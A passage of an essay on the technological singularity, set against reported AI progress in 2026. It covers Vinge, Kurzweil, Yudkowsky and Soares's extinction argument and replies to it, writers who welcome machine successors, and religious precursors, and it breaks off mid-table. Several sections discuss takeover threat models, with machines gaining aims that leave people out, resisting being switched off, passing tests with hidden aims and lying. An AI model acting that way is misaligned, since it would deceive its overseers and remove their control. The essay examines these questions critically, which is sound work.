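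That objection rules out infinite growth but not Vinge's forecast. If physical limits capped the pace in this example at 1,000, which is 10,000 times its starting value, the curve would reach that cap only about nine hours before the supposed singularity. Vinge in any case described "an exponential runaway", which strictly speaking has no singularity. His forecast requires change to become too fast for people to follow, and that can happen at a finite speed.

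Measurements of AI do not yet show a curve heading for infinity. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* tested how well straight lines, hyperbolas (the shape of the second curve) and other curves predicted held-back results. Progress had sped up on three of its four measures. On those three, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and one for other models. The line for reasoning models was two to three times as steep. This suggests a single change of pace so far, but the early part of runaway growth might look much the same, as the first two rows of the table show.

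### Vinge's forecast in December 2026

Vinge predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years. Because an acquaintance had complained that AI enthusiasts had already been saying this for thirty years, he also gave dates, writing that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. The thirty years ended in March 2023, but the wider range has four years left. Unlike Tipler's current theory, the forecast can therefore still fail on a known date.

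Machines are already superhuman at some things. The newsletter Telling the Future reported that an internal OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. But Good's definition required a machine to surpass people at every intellectual activity. The most relevant evidence is therefore how much of the work of designing better AI the machines can do themselves.

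In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that the company's AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, completed an estimated 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 per cent. The agents succeeded at 79 per cent of jobs monitoring a model's training, but at only 25 per cent of jobs writing the code that runs finished models for users. Better models may not explain the whole increase since March, because researchers may also have changed which tasks they gave the agents.

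People still supplied most of the ideas. Researchers working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, credited humans with every central idea for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, some said they had developed ideas in conversation with the company's coding agent, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026). One researcher had no confidence that humans would keep their lead for long. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reported that the company does not know how to achieve full self-improvement safely.

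Estimates of the resulting speed vary widely. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, sent four researchers to Anthropic for eleven weeks. They concluded that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) gave the range of uncertainty as about 1.3 to 3 times in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Outsiders cannot check the estimate because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence (Mother Jones, *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?*, 2026).

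OpenAI's figures on a similar index of general ability are less dramatic. The Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models had gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's figure is about a sixth higher, although the two cover different periods.

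A third measure, pretraining loss, suggests a sharper change. It measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi reviewed the losses OpenAI had published for its models. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses despite being almost three years apart, but improvement resumed with GPT-5.3, and he called the gain from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 a huge leap.

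A leap in pretraining does not mean that AI as a whole has sped up as much. Almost all of OpenAI's progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 came from later stages of training, which pretraining loss does not measure. OpenAI also tested on only a small amount of text, and the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve may be an artefact of the measurement.

Several forecasters now expect Vinge's singularity well before his deadline. Mother Jones quoted Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, as expecting an intelligence explosion in 2027. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi put the chance of AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under half, and said he would be surprised if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028. These forecasts have changed quickly and could shift later again, but a date before 2030 now looks plausible.

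### Does competition make it inevitable?

Vinge wrote that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will." He argued that every advance in automation brings such economic and military advantages that a country which forbids it merely ensures that someone else gets it first. He thought progress would continue even if all the world's governments understood the danger and were in "deadly fear" of it.

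Vinge's argument about competition between governments is in tension with his own account of the danger. A government races because it expects to benefit from winning, but a superhuman machine that nobody can control is no use to the country that builds it. Governments that fully believed Vinge would have a strong reason to stop together. His best answer would be that every advance short of that machine benefits the country that makes it, and that nobody knows which advance will produce the machine.

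In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model from November to January, by at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment (making a model act as its developers intend). He called the delay substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Although Amodei wants to slow down, he shares Vinge's argument against a full halt, which he considered "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

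The delay may achieve little by itself, because holding back one training run does not stop a company's other research or its rivals' work. Amodei said that he would extend the delay if safety progress by January did not satisfy the company, WPXI reported. Outsiders cannot confirm the dates, as Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objected. It noted that Anthropic had already told investors in October about a delay of more than a month, but accepted that the company had probably moved something, since a false statement in a share prospectus carries legal risk.

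OpenAI also paused its biggest training run for a few weeks after finding that Astra was extremely good at hacking, according to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026). Outside testers then told the company they could not tell whether the model was safe, but OpenAI released it anyway. In July, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter that described intense pressure on each company and country not to slow down alone (reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*).

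These cases support Vinge's claim that competition defeats restraint by a single company, but they provide much less evidence about rules that bind everyone. Amodei has asked for such rules. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* described his proposal that every leading developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build its successor, except for safety work.

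Vinge also assumed that a country that holds back hands the lead to others. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argued that slowing American companies would slow China as well, because Chinese companies learn from American models and would have less to copy or steal. If so, an American law could give everyone more time, though the effect would shrink as Chinese companies came to rely on their own research.

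Governments have shown little interest in a joint slowdown. According to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported Amodei when he first proposed one in September 2026. President Trump rejected the idea, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called it an attempt to hold back China. Each government feared losing the race to the other, much as Vinge predicted, but neither was acting out of the deadly fear of the machines that he had imagined.

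## Why does one forecast lead some writers to paradise and others to extinction?

Kurzweil expects the singularity to free people from disease and death, while Yudkowsky expects superhuman AI to kill everyone, but they agree about most of what happens first. Both think that machines will become better than people at designing machines, that each improvement will speed up the next, and that people who rely only on their own brains will then stop deciding what happens. Good and Vinge had already combined these premises.

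Kurzweil and Yudkowsky disagree about what the machines will aim at and whether humans will still be separate from them. Some other writers accept that machines will replace humanity and don't mind. Others doubt that clever machines can change society as fast as the forecast requires.

### Six epochs

Kurzweil worked on text recognition, speech recognition and music synthesisers, and later joined Google. *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005) describes the history of the universe as the growth of patterns of information and divides it into six epochs, each using the methods of the one before to create something new.

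| Epoch | What carries the information | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Physics and chemistry | Atoms and molecules | Carbon forms complicated molecules |
| 2. Biology | DNA | Living things copy themselves and evolve |
| 3. Brains | Nerve cells | Animals recognise patterns, and humans imagine alternatives |
| 4. Technology | Hardware and software | Machines store and evaluate information |
| 5. Merger | Brains joined to machines | Thought outgrows the human skull |
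| 6. The universe wakes up | Matter and energy everywhere | Intelligence spreads out from the Earth |

The singularity begins with the fifth epoch. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil placed humanity in the fourth epoch and expected the fifth to start by 2029, when a machine would pass a demanding version of the Turing test. He kept 2045 as the date of the singularity itself.

The sequence resembles Teilhard's scale of complexity, except that Kurzweil's minds turn all matter into computers instead of leaving it behind. How quickly they do so depends on whether anything can travel faster than light. Kurzweil admitted that faster-than-light travel was highly speculative, but he thought there were hints that it might be possible.

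### Accelerating returns

Kurzweil calls his version of the accelerating-change thesis the law of accelerating returns. He compared the effect to lily pads that double in number every few days. A lake's owner sees that they cover less than 1 per cent of the water and goes on holiday. Seven doublings later there are 128 times as many, the lake is full and his fish are dead.

In 2005 Kurzweil estimated that the pace of progress was doubling every decade. If the pace in the year 2000 counts as one year of progress per year, the total for the twenty-first century is

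∫₀¹⁰⁰ 2^(*t*/10) d*t* = (10 / ln 2) × (2¹⁰ − 1) ≈ 14,800 years.

Kurzweil's own figure was about 20,000 years of progress, which is roughly the total if each decade is counted at the pace it reaches by its end. Either way, the century brings roughly a thousand times as much progress as the one before, because ten doublings multiply the pace by 1,024.

A year of progress is much harder to define. Kurzweil's evidence was a chart of milestones on which the gaps shrink from two billion years between the origin of life and complex cells to fourteen years between the personal computer and the World Wide Web. To show that he hadn't picked the events to suit himself, he combined fifteen lists by different compilers and found the same trend. But all the compilers were looking back from the present, and people remember recent events in finer detail. A historian who named ten turning points in the past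 century, ten in the past thousand years and ten in all of prehistory would produce a similar chart even if the pace had never changed. Combining more lists removes the compilers' individual quirks but not this shared bias towards recent events.

The price of computing is better evidence because engineers can measure it. By Kurzweil's count, a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power, after inflation, when he wrote the 2024 book as it had in 2005. That is about one doubling every sixteen months, which is slower than the yearly doubling he described in 2005. Yearly doubling would have given an increase of about 260,000 times over eighteen years.

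The falling price of computing is not enough to predict when a machine will think like a person. In Science Friday's *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), Kurzweil said he had assumed that human abilities require about a trillion calculations a second, and had used his chart of the computing power one dollar buys to work out when computers would reach that speed. A laboratory with a thousand dollars to spend would reach it ten doublings sooner, or about thirteen years earlier at the recent rate. The date also depends on software. In 2005 Kurzweil expected the software to come largely from scanning the brain and working out how each region operates, which neuroscientists have not finished doing. In 2024 he instead credited the recent breakthroughs to better algorithms and large collections of data.

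Kurzweil's date for human-level AI has held up better than his critics expected. He told Science Friday that when he first proposed 2029, in 1999, experts at a Stanford conference estimated that it would take a hundred years on average. In 2010 he rated his own forecasts 86 per cent accurate, but some independent estimates were much lower, according to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025).

Kurzweil's predictions have been less accurate outside computing. In 2003 James Watson, who helped to discover the structure of DNA, predicted that within fifty years drugs would let people eat as much as they wanted without gaining weight. Kurzweil replied in his 2005 book that such drugs would be available in five to ten years, since researchers had already produced the effect in mice. The weight-loss drugs that later became popular work mainly by reducing appetite. Kurzweil also forecast that machines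 in the 2020s would make almost any physical product from cheap raw materials, and nobody has built one. Drugs and factories need trials, materials and permission, and the time it takes to get these does not halve every sixteen months.

### People who become the machines

Kurzweil agrees that "unaided" people will not be able to follow what the machines are doing, but he is hopeful because he doesn't expect people to stay unaided. In 2005 he predicted that billions of nanobots, robots about the size of blood cells, would enter the brain through its capillaries and work alongside its neurons. In the 2024 book he expected people to connect the outer layers of their brains to computers in the cloud during the 2030s. AI would then be "an extension of ourselves" rather than a competitor.

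Ray Kurzweil described the singularity as "neither utopian nor dystopian", and warned that it would also make people's destructive impulses more powerful. In 2024 he wrote that if humanity mishandles the transition, "our very survival is in question". But the future he describes is mostly happy. People live as long as they want, nanobots clean up pollution, and civilisation remains human because "future machines will be human, even if they are not biological".

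That last claim is the weakest part of his argument. On his own figures, the artificial part of a person's mind will have thousands of times the capacity of the biological part soon after the two are joined, and millions of times by 2045, so the biological part would do almost none of the thinking. The person would become a much more capable version of herself if the artificial part shared her aims, but a small component of something else if it did not. Connecting a brain to a machine does not ensure that they share aims, so engineers would still have to know how to give the machine the right ones.

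The timing is also a problem, because Kurzweil expects machines to match people by 2029 but the brain connections only in the 2030s. For some years, machines would be at least as capable as people, with no merged humans to keep up with them. When Science Friday asked him how people could avoid losing control, he mentioned guidelines that AI researchers had drawn up and the fear of lawsuits, which gives companies a strong motive to avoid harm. Lawsuits do deter ordinary negligence, but they do little to deter a company from risking human extinction, since no one would survive to sue.

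Kurzweil also had to explain what would happen to people who refused to merge. In a dialogue at the end of his first chapter, Molly, a woman from 2004, questions George, a machine from 2048. George promises that machines feel reverence for their biological ancestors, and Molly concludes that she will be his "revered pet". Kurzweil, also a character in the dialogue, points out that all life on Earth accounts for less than a millionth of the matter and energy in the solar system, so preserving it would take almost nothing from the machines. He compares this to people's efforts to save the rainforest today, and Molly replies that this is just what she was afraid of.

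Molly's reply is a good one. Like Tipler, Kurzweil offers a low cost where he needs a motive.

### Aims that leave people out

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argue the opposite in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The book is about artificial superintelligence, which MIRI (2024) defined as AI that substantially surpasses humans in every activity that matters strategically, including science, business and war. Their case rests on four claims.

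Engineers grow modern AI rather than designing it piece by piece as they do traditional software, according to the book's online *Resources for Chapter 2*. A model consists of billions of numbers. A training program gives it a task, measures the error, and nudges every number in the direction that would have reduced it. After enough repetitions, the model performs well. Its makers can see what it does, but they can't tell from the numbers what it is trying to achieve.

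Training also rewards behaviour, and many different aims can produce the same behaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who ate energy-rich food and had many children, but it produced people who care about sweetness and sex rather than calories or spreading their genes, and who went on to invent calorie-free sweeteners and contraception. A machine trained to be helpful might likewise end up pursuing something that resembled helpfulness only during training.

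Most aims of that kind make no provision for people. Eden found that nearly every serious account of the danger attributes it to a machine's indifference to people, not to hatred or a robot uprising like those in films. Hunters drove the sea mink to extinction because they wanted its fur, and people building a motorway kill the ants in the way without bearing them a grudge. A machine with almost any large project could use the Earth's energy and materials, and would be more likely to complete the project if people could not switch it off.

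Finally, people could not stop a machine that surpassed them at science, persuasion and strategy. It would win a conflict with them, and they would have no chance to learn from the mistake and try again.

*The problem* (2025), MIRI's introduction to the subject, argues that most of the things a superintelligence might want are incompatible with human life. Nobody can predict exactly what it would do, and the document calls it a fallacy to conclude from this, as people sometimes do, that a good outcome is as likely as a bad one. In the same way, someone who doesn't know which number will win a lottery shouldn't put his own chance of winning at half.

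The book's conclusion is more conditional than its title might suggest. MIRI holds that "the expected outcome is human extinction" if researchers build superintelligence with anything like present methods and understanding, but it thinks governments can still prevent this if they act forcefully enough. Yudkowsky and Soares want a worldwide halt to superintelligence development, so they are less fatalistic than Vinge, who thought nobody could prevent the singularity.

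### Replies to Yudkowsky and Soares

One weakness of the argument about possible aims is that developers do not choose a machine's aims at random. Most ways of arranging a tonne of steel, glass and rubber don't make a car, but car factories make cars, so counting the possibilities cannot settle what aims a machine will have. Language models also learn from an enormous amount of human writing, which might pull their aims towards human ones. Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that a car maker understands every part, whereas an AI developer selects for good behaviour in tests, which a machine with the wrong aims might pass. The comparison with cars doesn't show that training is as reliable as a production line.

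A similar objection applies to the comparison with evolution. Evolution has no foresight, and nobody checks what the resulting creatures care about, whereas developers can examine a model, test it in unusual situations and retrain it. Dog breeding is a closer comparison, and in a few thousand years it produced animals that are mostly safe to keep in a house with children. But dogs are less intelligent than their owners, and breeders can dispose of a dangerous one, which may not be true of an AI more intelligent than its developers.

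80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* lists several published critiques of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, including the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* An accountant's clients may find his tastes incomprehensible, but they are safe as long as he never steals. An AI might similarly have very strange aims and still reliably refuse to deceive people or seize power. Training a machine to refuse firmly may be much easier than giving it the whole of human morality, but the refusal has to hold in a machine far more capable than any on which people have tested it.

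*Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, by Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, is another critique. The charge of unfalsifiability is partly fair. Nobody could confirm a forecast of extinction afterwards, and if good behaviour is taken as a sign of concealment and bad behaviour as a sign of bad aims, no observation can count against the theory. But its separate claims are testable. Researchers can train a model to pursue a particular aim and see whether it keeps that aim in new situations, and they can measure whether more capable models become harder to correct. Yudkowsky and Soares would have a stronger case if they said in advance which results would make them less worried.

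The speed of the intelligence explosion also affects the danger. In a discussion of *The problem* on the web forum LessWrong, a commenter argued that three years of working with nearly human-level AI would make a machine takeover about a third as likely, because developers would see faults while they could still repair them. Prospect quoted Kokotajlo's claim that researchers were catching AI systems saying things the systems apparently knew to be false, though nobody had instructed or trained them to lie. This supports the claim that training can produce something other than what its makers intended. It also shows that people can detect the problem early, at least while AI systems are still poor at hiding their lies.

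These replies make it hard to justify such confidence in the argument, though they do not refute it. Someone who gave each of the four claims a 90 per cent chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones were true, would put the chance of extinction by this route at about 66 per cent. That is easily high enough to justify a halt, but well below the certainty implied by "everyone dies". Someone who gave each claim an even chance would arrive at about 6 per cent, which most people would still consider an unacceptable risk of a fatal crash when boarding an aeroplane.

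### Writers who welcome successors

The roboticist Hans Moravec expected machines to take over from humanity and was content with that. Kurzweil quotes Moravec's *Robot* (1999), which describes the robots of the 2040s as our "evolutionary heirs" and as "children of our minds" that will learn human skills and share human values. In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec imagined that people would benefit from the machines' labour for a while and then fade away like elderly parents. Anyone who wanted to go with the machines would be able to have a robot surgeon copy their brain into a computer, a little at a time.

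Hugo de Garis, an Australian computer scientist, predicted in *The Artilect War* (2005) that people would fight over whether to build "artilects", machines with godlike intelligence, and that billions would die. He called the supporters Cosmists and the opponents Terrans. Cosmists think that creating vastly greater minds is worth risking human extinction. De Garis sympathised with them, although the prospect also frightened him.

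Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns from rewards, gave a calmer version in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He argued that nobody can decide for humanity as a whole, that researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works and won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will tend to gain resources and power. He thought people could choose whether to view the result with horror or with the pride parents take in their children.

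Sutton's reasons are stronger support for his prediction that machines will take over than for his pride in it. An inevitable change can still be bad, so a case for welcoming this one has to show that the future would be good. Defenders usually argue that thought and feeling matter wherever they occur, so a preference for human beings is a prejudice like racism. Tipler took a similar view of the human species, but he also promised that individual people would be resurrected.

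Someone can accept that machines matter as much as people and still object to being replaced by them. A government that killed a city's inhabitants could not excuse itself by moving in an equal number of happier ones. Advocates of succession tend to compare the total value in the universe before and after, which leaves out the people who lose their lives, their children or their say in what happens. The comparison with parents has the same gap, because a mother may be glad that her children will outlive her without agreeing that they can take her house. This objection would be much weaker if humanity dwindled because people freely had fewer children, but few of the forecasts give people that much choice.

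Writers also make different factual predictions about what the successors would be like. *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* predicts that machines able to do science and engineering would probably kill everyone and then create nothing else of significant value. If so, humanity would go extinct without leaving the heirs Moravec expected. Moravec assumed that the machines would share human values, which Yudkowsky and Soares deny. His forecast therefore depends on solving the same technical problem as Kurzweil's, even though he was willing to accept the end of humanity. Eden cites the philosopher David Pearce's question about this uncertainty, "Will our successors be our descendants?"

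### Institutions and the pace of change

Kurzweil, Yudkowsky and Moravec all expect superhuman intelligence to change the world almost as soon as it exists. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) doubt this in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They announced a new research organisation, STABL, and explained its outlook with a chart that sorts people by how seriously they take AI's power to transform society and how seriously they take the obstacles between a capable machine and its effects.

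Many heads of AI companies take AI's power seriously but give little weight to the obstacles. So do some of the industry's fiercest critics, who see slowing the improvement of AI as the main way to keep people safe. By this measure, Kurzweil and Yudkowsky belong in the same group. The opposite group treats present professions and rules as fixed and wants technology to fit round them. Kapoor and colleagues criticise this group too, citing people who resist self-driving cars even though the cars are safer than human drivers. They place themselves among the smaller number who take both the power and the obstacles seriously.

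Suppose, for example, that a new drug takes ten years, three for discovery and seven for trials and approval. If AI makes discovery a thousand times faster, the drug still takes slightly more than seven years. Halving the time for trials and approval would save more. Kapoor and colleagues therefore want to ask how testing could become quicker, perhaps by doing more of it in computer simulations, and how regulators would have to change. Kurzweil's forecast about slimming drugs went wrong at the testing and approval stage.

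Their doubt about machines that design better machines is more limited. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, and they take self-improvement seriously enough to test for it. But they see a "growing chasm" between tasks whose answers are easy to check and open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. This fits the evidence that people still supply most of the main ideas at OpenAI. The result applies only to the models they tested, and they plan to repeat the experiment as models improve. They will lose one of their reasons for expecting slower change than Kurzweil does if the papers start to pass review.

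These writers disagree most sharply over whether people will keep making the decisions. *AI as Normal Technology*, which Narayanan and Kapoor published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, compares AI to electricity and the internet. Electricity changed nearly everything, but people still decided where to install it. The paper objects that both utopian and dystopian writers treat AI as a separate species.

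Obstacles do not slow everything equally, however. A hospital needs approval, training and money before it can use a new system. A criminal needs none of these to attack the hospital, and a machine that had escaped its makers' control would also act without approval. Slow institutions may thus delay the paradise more than the catastrophe. Kapoor and colleagues propose resilience, the ability of a society to withstand and recover from harm, which they call the most neglected defence. Resilience is a sensible answer to attacks on hospitals and power grids, but it would achieve very little against a superintelligence of the kind Yudkowsky and Soares describe, so it matters a great deal whether one can exist soon.

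The physicist Eric Chaisson, whose work Eden discusses, accepts acceleration and superintelligence but denies that they would be a real break in history. He argues that, on a cosmic scale, the step would be no more important than the earlier appearance of other complex systems. He may be right, but the extinction of the dinosaurs was also minor on that scale, so a step that is minor in cosmic terms could still be disastrous for humans.

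### The same five years, told twice

Suppose that by the end of 2031 machines do nine-tenths of all paid work and nearly all scientific research. Governments tax the companies that own the machines, and pay every adult more than the average wage of 2026. Doctors can cure most cancers, although no human understands the research behind the cures. Parliaments still vote, but machines draft the plans and no member can check them. The machines have killed nobody, but people no longer know how to run the hospitals or the power grid without them.

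In the utopian version, Ana used to leave for the laboratory before her children woke up and spend her days moving drops of liquid from one tube to another. Now machines do her job, and she has breakfast with her children. The same machines found the drug that saved her mother's life. She receives an income every month whatever she does, so she has taken up the cello again. Politicians who once argued for years over a single hospital now have plans that work.

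In the catastrophic version, Ana trained for fifteen years to study cancer, and no laboratory in the world has any use for her. She lives on a payment she can't bargain over, because a strike by people who do no work would stop nothing. Her member of parliament votes for plans he can't understand. A drug that nobody understands keeps her mother alive, and only the machines can make it. If the payments or the medicine stopped, Ana would have no way to get them back, and she has no trade to live by, as her grandparents did.

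Both accounts fit all the facts, including everyone's income, illnesses and votes, but they value those facts differently. In the happy version, work is a burden that Ana has escaped, and in the grim one it gave her skill, standing and the power to refuse. Someone who cares mainly about health and comfort will think she has gained enormously, while someone who thinks people should govern themselves will notice that her vote no longer controls anything and call her situation a loss of control, however pleasant it is.

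Readers of the first version will probably also assume that the money keeps coming in 2032, while readers of the second will expect it to stop. They disagree about facts, not values, and the writers in this dispute would argue about those facts too. Kurzweil would expect Ana to join her mind to the machines within a few years. Yudkowsky and Soares would say that she is alive only because the machines still need people. Moravec might tell her to enjoy her retirement. Kapoor and colleagues would ask who had let people forget how to run the power grid, and would doubt that hospitals and parliaments could change so much in five years.

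A person can also believe both stories. Prospect contrasted Narayanan and Kapoor's work with a forecast of almost unbelievable prosperity and health, alongside machines whose goals are unknowable and dangerous. On that view, Ana's real happiness is no evidence that she is safe.

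## Does the singularity descend from religious ideas about the end of the world?

Forecasts of a singularity sound so much like Christian teaching about the last days that people have joked about it for decades. A character in Ken MacLeod's novel *The Cassini Division* (1998) calls the singularity "the Rapture for nerds", after the belief that Christ will lift the faithful bodily into heaven. There are three claims in the joke, and each needs separate evidence: that later writers took the idea from Teilhard or some other religious source, that the stories share a structure, whether or not anyone copied, and that the forecast must therefore be false.

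Teilhard certainly influenced Tipler, but he seems to have had little or no influence on Good and Vinge. Hopeful forecasts of the singularity resemble ancient apocalypses, much more than forecasts of extinction do. These influences and resemblances do not settle whether the singularity will happen.

Wiley (2017), in *Theologies of Information*, conflated the three claims. The essay matches Kurzweil's six epochs to stages in *The Phenomenon of Man* and points out that Kurzweil's 2005 book never mentions Teilhard. Wiley found the omission telling because writers about the early internet had often mentioned Teilhard, and concluded that Kurzweil's forecast came from a "properly theological conceit" and not from reasoning. But a writer who had never used Teilhard's work would also leave him out, so the omission can't be evidence of borrowing if a citation would be.

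### Was Teilhard the first?

Steinhart (2008), a philosopher who admires Teilhard, makes the best case for him. In *Teilhard de Chardin and Transhumanism*, he called Teilhard "almost surely the first" to describe technology accelerating towards a singularity in which human intelligence becomes superintelligence. Steinhart was writing for transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind.

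Some of his evidence is good. Teilhard wrote that the world's machines were forming a single network and "accelerating and multiplying their own growth". In *The Phenomenon of Man*, he suggested that thought might one day "artificially perfect the thinking instrument itself". This resembles the feedback process that Good described about twenty years later, although Teilhard was thinking of brains and genes rather than machines.

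However, Steinhart found two candidates for a singularity in Teilhard. In the first, people merge with their technology, roughly as Kurzweil expects. In the second, which comes later, human intelligence reaches a critical point and leaves matter behind. Steinhart reserved the name "Teilhardian Singularity" for this second event, which Teilhard identified with the return of Christ. Vinge predicted no such event, and Teilhard thought that spreading through space, which Kurzweil, Moravec and Tipler all expect, was a dead end.

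Steinhart also modernised Teilhard's vocabulary, and said so. He replaced consciousness with computation, and measured a thing's complexity by the work a computer would need to do to simulate it. The pleroma, the spiritual fullness that souls enter at the end, became a network of infinitely powerful computers underlying ordinary matter. These changes make Teilhard sound much more like Kurzweil, so a good part of the resemblance comes from Steinhart.

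For example, Steinhart and Wiley both matched Teilhard's ideas to Kurzweil's six epochs, but in different ways. Steinhart sorted the ideas into Kurzweil's six, but later listed four stages that Teilhard had recognised: stars, planets, living things and intelligence. Wiley counted six stages, but they begin with the formation of the Earth, include a separate stage for humankind and have none for technology.

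Other writers had described much of this before Teilhard began his book in 1938. In a 1909 essay, the American historian Henry Adams proposed that the length of each phase of history, in years, is the square root of the length of the phase before it. He gave the mechanical age 300 years, from 1600 to 1900. The electrical age would then last √300, or about 17 years, and the next age √17, or about four years, which would bring human thought to the limit of its possibilities in 1921. If the mechanical age lasted a century longer, the date would be about 2025. The rule doesn't work, because the square root of a length of time depends on the unit. Measured in months, the mechanical age lasts 3,600 months, so the electrical age lasts 60 months, or five years instead of 17.

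Adams described acceleration but not superhuman minds. The Marxist physicist J. D. Bernal described such minds in *The World, the Flesh and the Devil* (1929). He imagined human brains living on in mechanical bodies, joining into compound minds, spreading through space and perhaps eventually becoming pure light. Teilhard was early, but calling him "almost surely the first" is too strong. Bernal reached a similar vision without any belief in God.

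### Who took what from whom

Even if Teilhard had been first, later writers might have worked out the idea for themselves. When two manuscripts contain the same odd mistake, textual scholars infer that one scribe probably copied from the other, or that both copied from a third. Similarly, a shared peculiar phrase is much better evidence of borrowing than a general thought such as "progress is speeding up", which can occur to anyone.

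Tipler took the phrase "Omega Point" from Teilhard, as he acknowledged, and his book with Barrow also discusses Teilhard. Steinhart thought that Moravec and other transhumanists had taken up ideas from that book, but Moravec came independently to the idea of bringing the dead back by computer. Steinhart also attributed to Kurzweil a weaker Omega Point theory, in which evolution moves towards our conception of God without ever reaching it. This similarity does not establish where Kurzweil got the idea.

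Julian Huxley, Teilhard's friend, popularised the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s. Streeter's *Transhumanism* describes Huxley's view as corporate, meaning that he wanted humanity as a whole to advance rather than to perfect individuals. In this he was closer to Teilhard than to most people who now use the word. But he wrote about human potential and did not forecast an intelligence explosion.

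Neither Good's argument for an intelligence explosion nor Vinge's essay mentions Teilhard. Good was already writing about an "explosion" in 1959, the year *The Phenomenon of Man* came out in English. Vinge cited Barrow and Tipler, which links him indirectly to Teilhard, but he credited Good and von Neumann for the singularity itself. He also cited *Star Maker* (1937), a novel by the agnostic Olaf Stapledon in which whole worlds join into a single mind, so he had a possible source for cosmic minds that owed nothing to Teilhard's book.

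Steinhart answers that many transhumanists use Teilhard's framework without knowing where it came from. They may, since ideas often spread without their authors' names. But nobody can distinguish this kind of influence from coincidence without some evidence of it, and outside Tipler's circle the evidence is weak.

### Older and wider sources

Religious ideas could also have shaped the singularity independently of Teilhard. In *The Religion of Technology* (1997), the historian David Noble argued that Christians had attached hopes of salvation to the useful arts for about a thousand years. The ninth-century philosopher John Scotus Eriugena held that humans had possessed these arts from the beginning, so practising them could help recover what Adam had lost. Francis Bacon wrote in 1620 that the arts and sciences could partly restore the power over nature that humans lost in the Fall. Noble traced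 the same hope in twentieth-century work on nuclear weapons, space travel, genetic engineering and AI.

Bacon stated his religious purpose himself, so Noble's claim about him is well supported. The case is weaker for computer scientists who held no such beliefs and had ordinary reasons to want better machines. Noble's account also covers so many technologies that it can't explain why people came to expect a singularity from AI and not from rockets.

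The Russian Orthodox thinker Nikolai Fedorov, who died in 1903, thought humanity's common task was to use science to bring all its ancestors back to life. His project is closer to Tipler's resurrection than anything in Teilhard is.

Religious ideas could also lead people to warn against intelligent machines. Arc's *The Deep Spiritual History of AI* describes how Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, took the golem of Jewish legend as his central metaphor for AI. The golem is a clay figure that sacred words bring to life. In *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), Wiener compared using automatic machines for private profit or nuclear war to the sin of sorcery.

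### Comparing the stories

The scholar of religion Robert Geraci made the fullest comparison between AI forecasts and ancient apocalypses. *Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2008) and his 2010 book with the same main title examine popular science books by robotics and AI researchers. He identified three features of early Jewish and Christian apocalypses: people feel alienated in the present world, long for a heavenly new one, and expect to receive purified bodies so that they can live there.

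The Jewish apocalypse known as 4 Ezra dates from the decades after Roman soldiers destroyed the Temple in Jerusalem in the year 70. Ezra asks why God lets the wicked prosper while his own people suffer, and an angel tells him that the age is nearly over. In Revelation, a new Jerusalem comes down from heaven and death is no more. Paul promised the Christians of Corinth that the dead would rise with imperishable bodies.

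Geraci found the same features in Moravec and Kurzweil, who gave them the authority of science. In their account, people learn slowly, forget quickly and die after a few decades, but machines will soon open up a virtual world where minds can live forever as software. The table adds a column for Yudkowsky and Soares to see whether the comparison also fits a forecast of extinction.

| Feature | Ancient apocalypses | Kurzweil and Moravec | Yudkowsky and Soares |
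|---|---|---|---|
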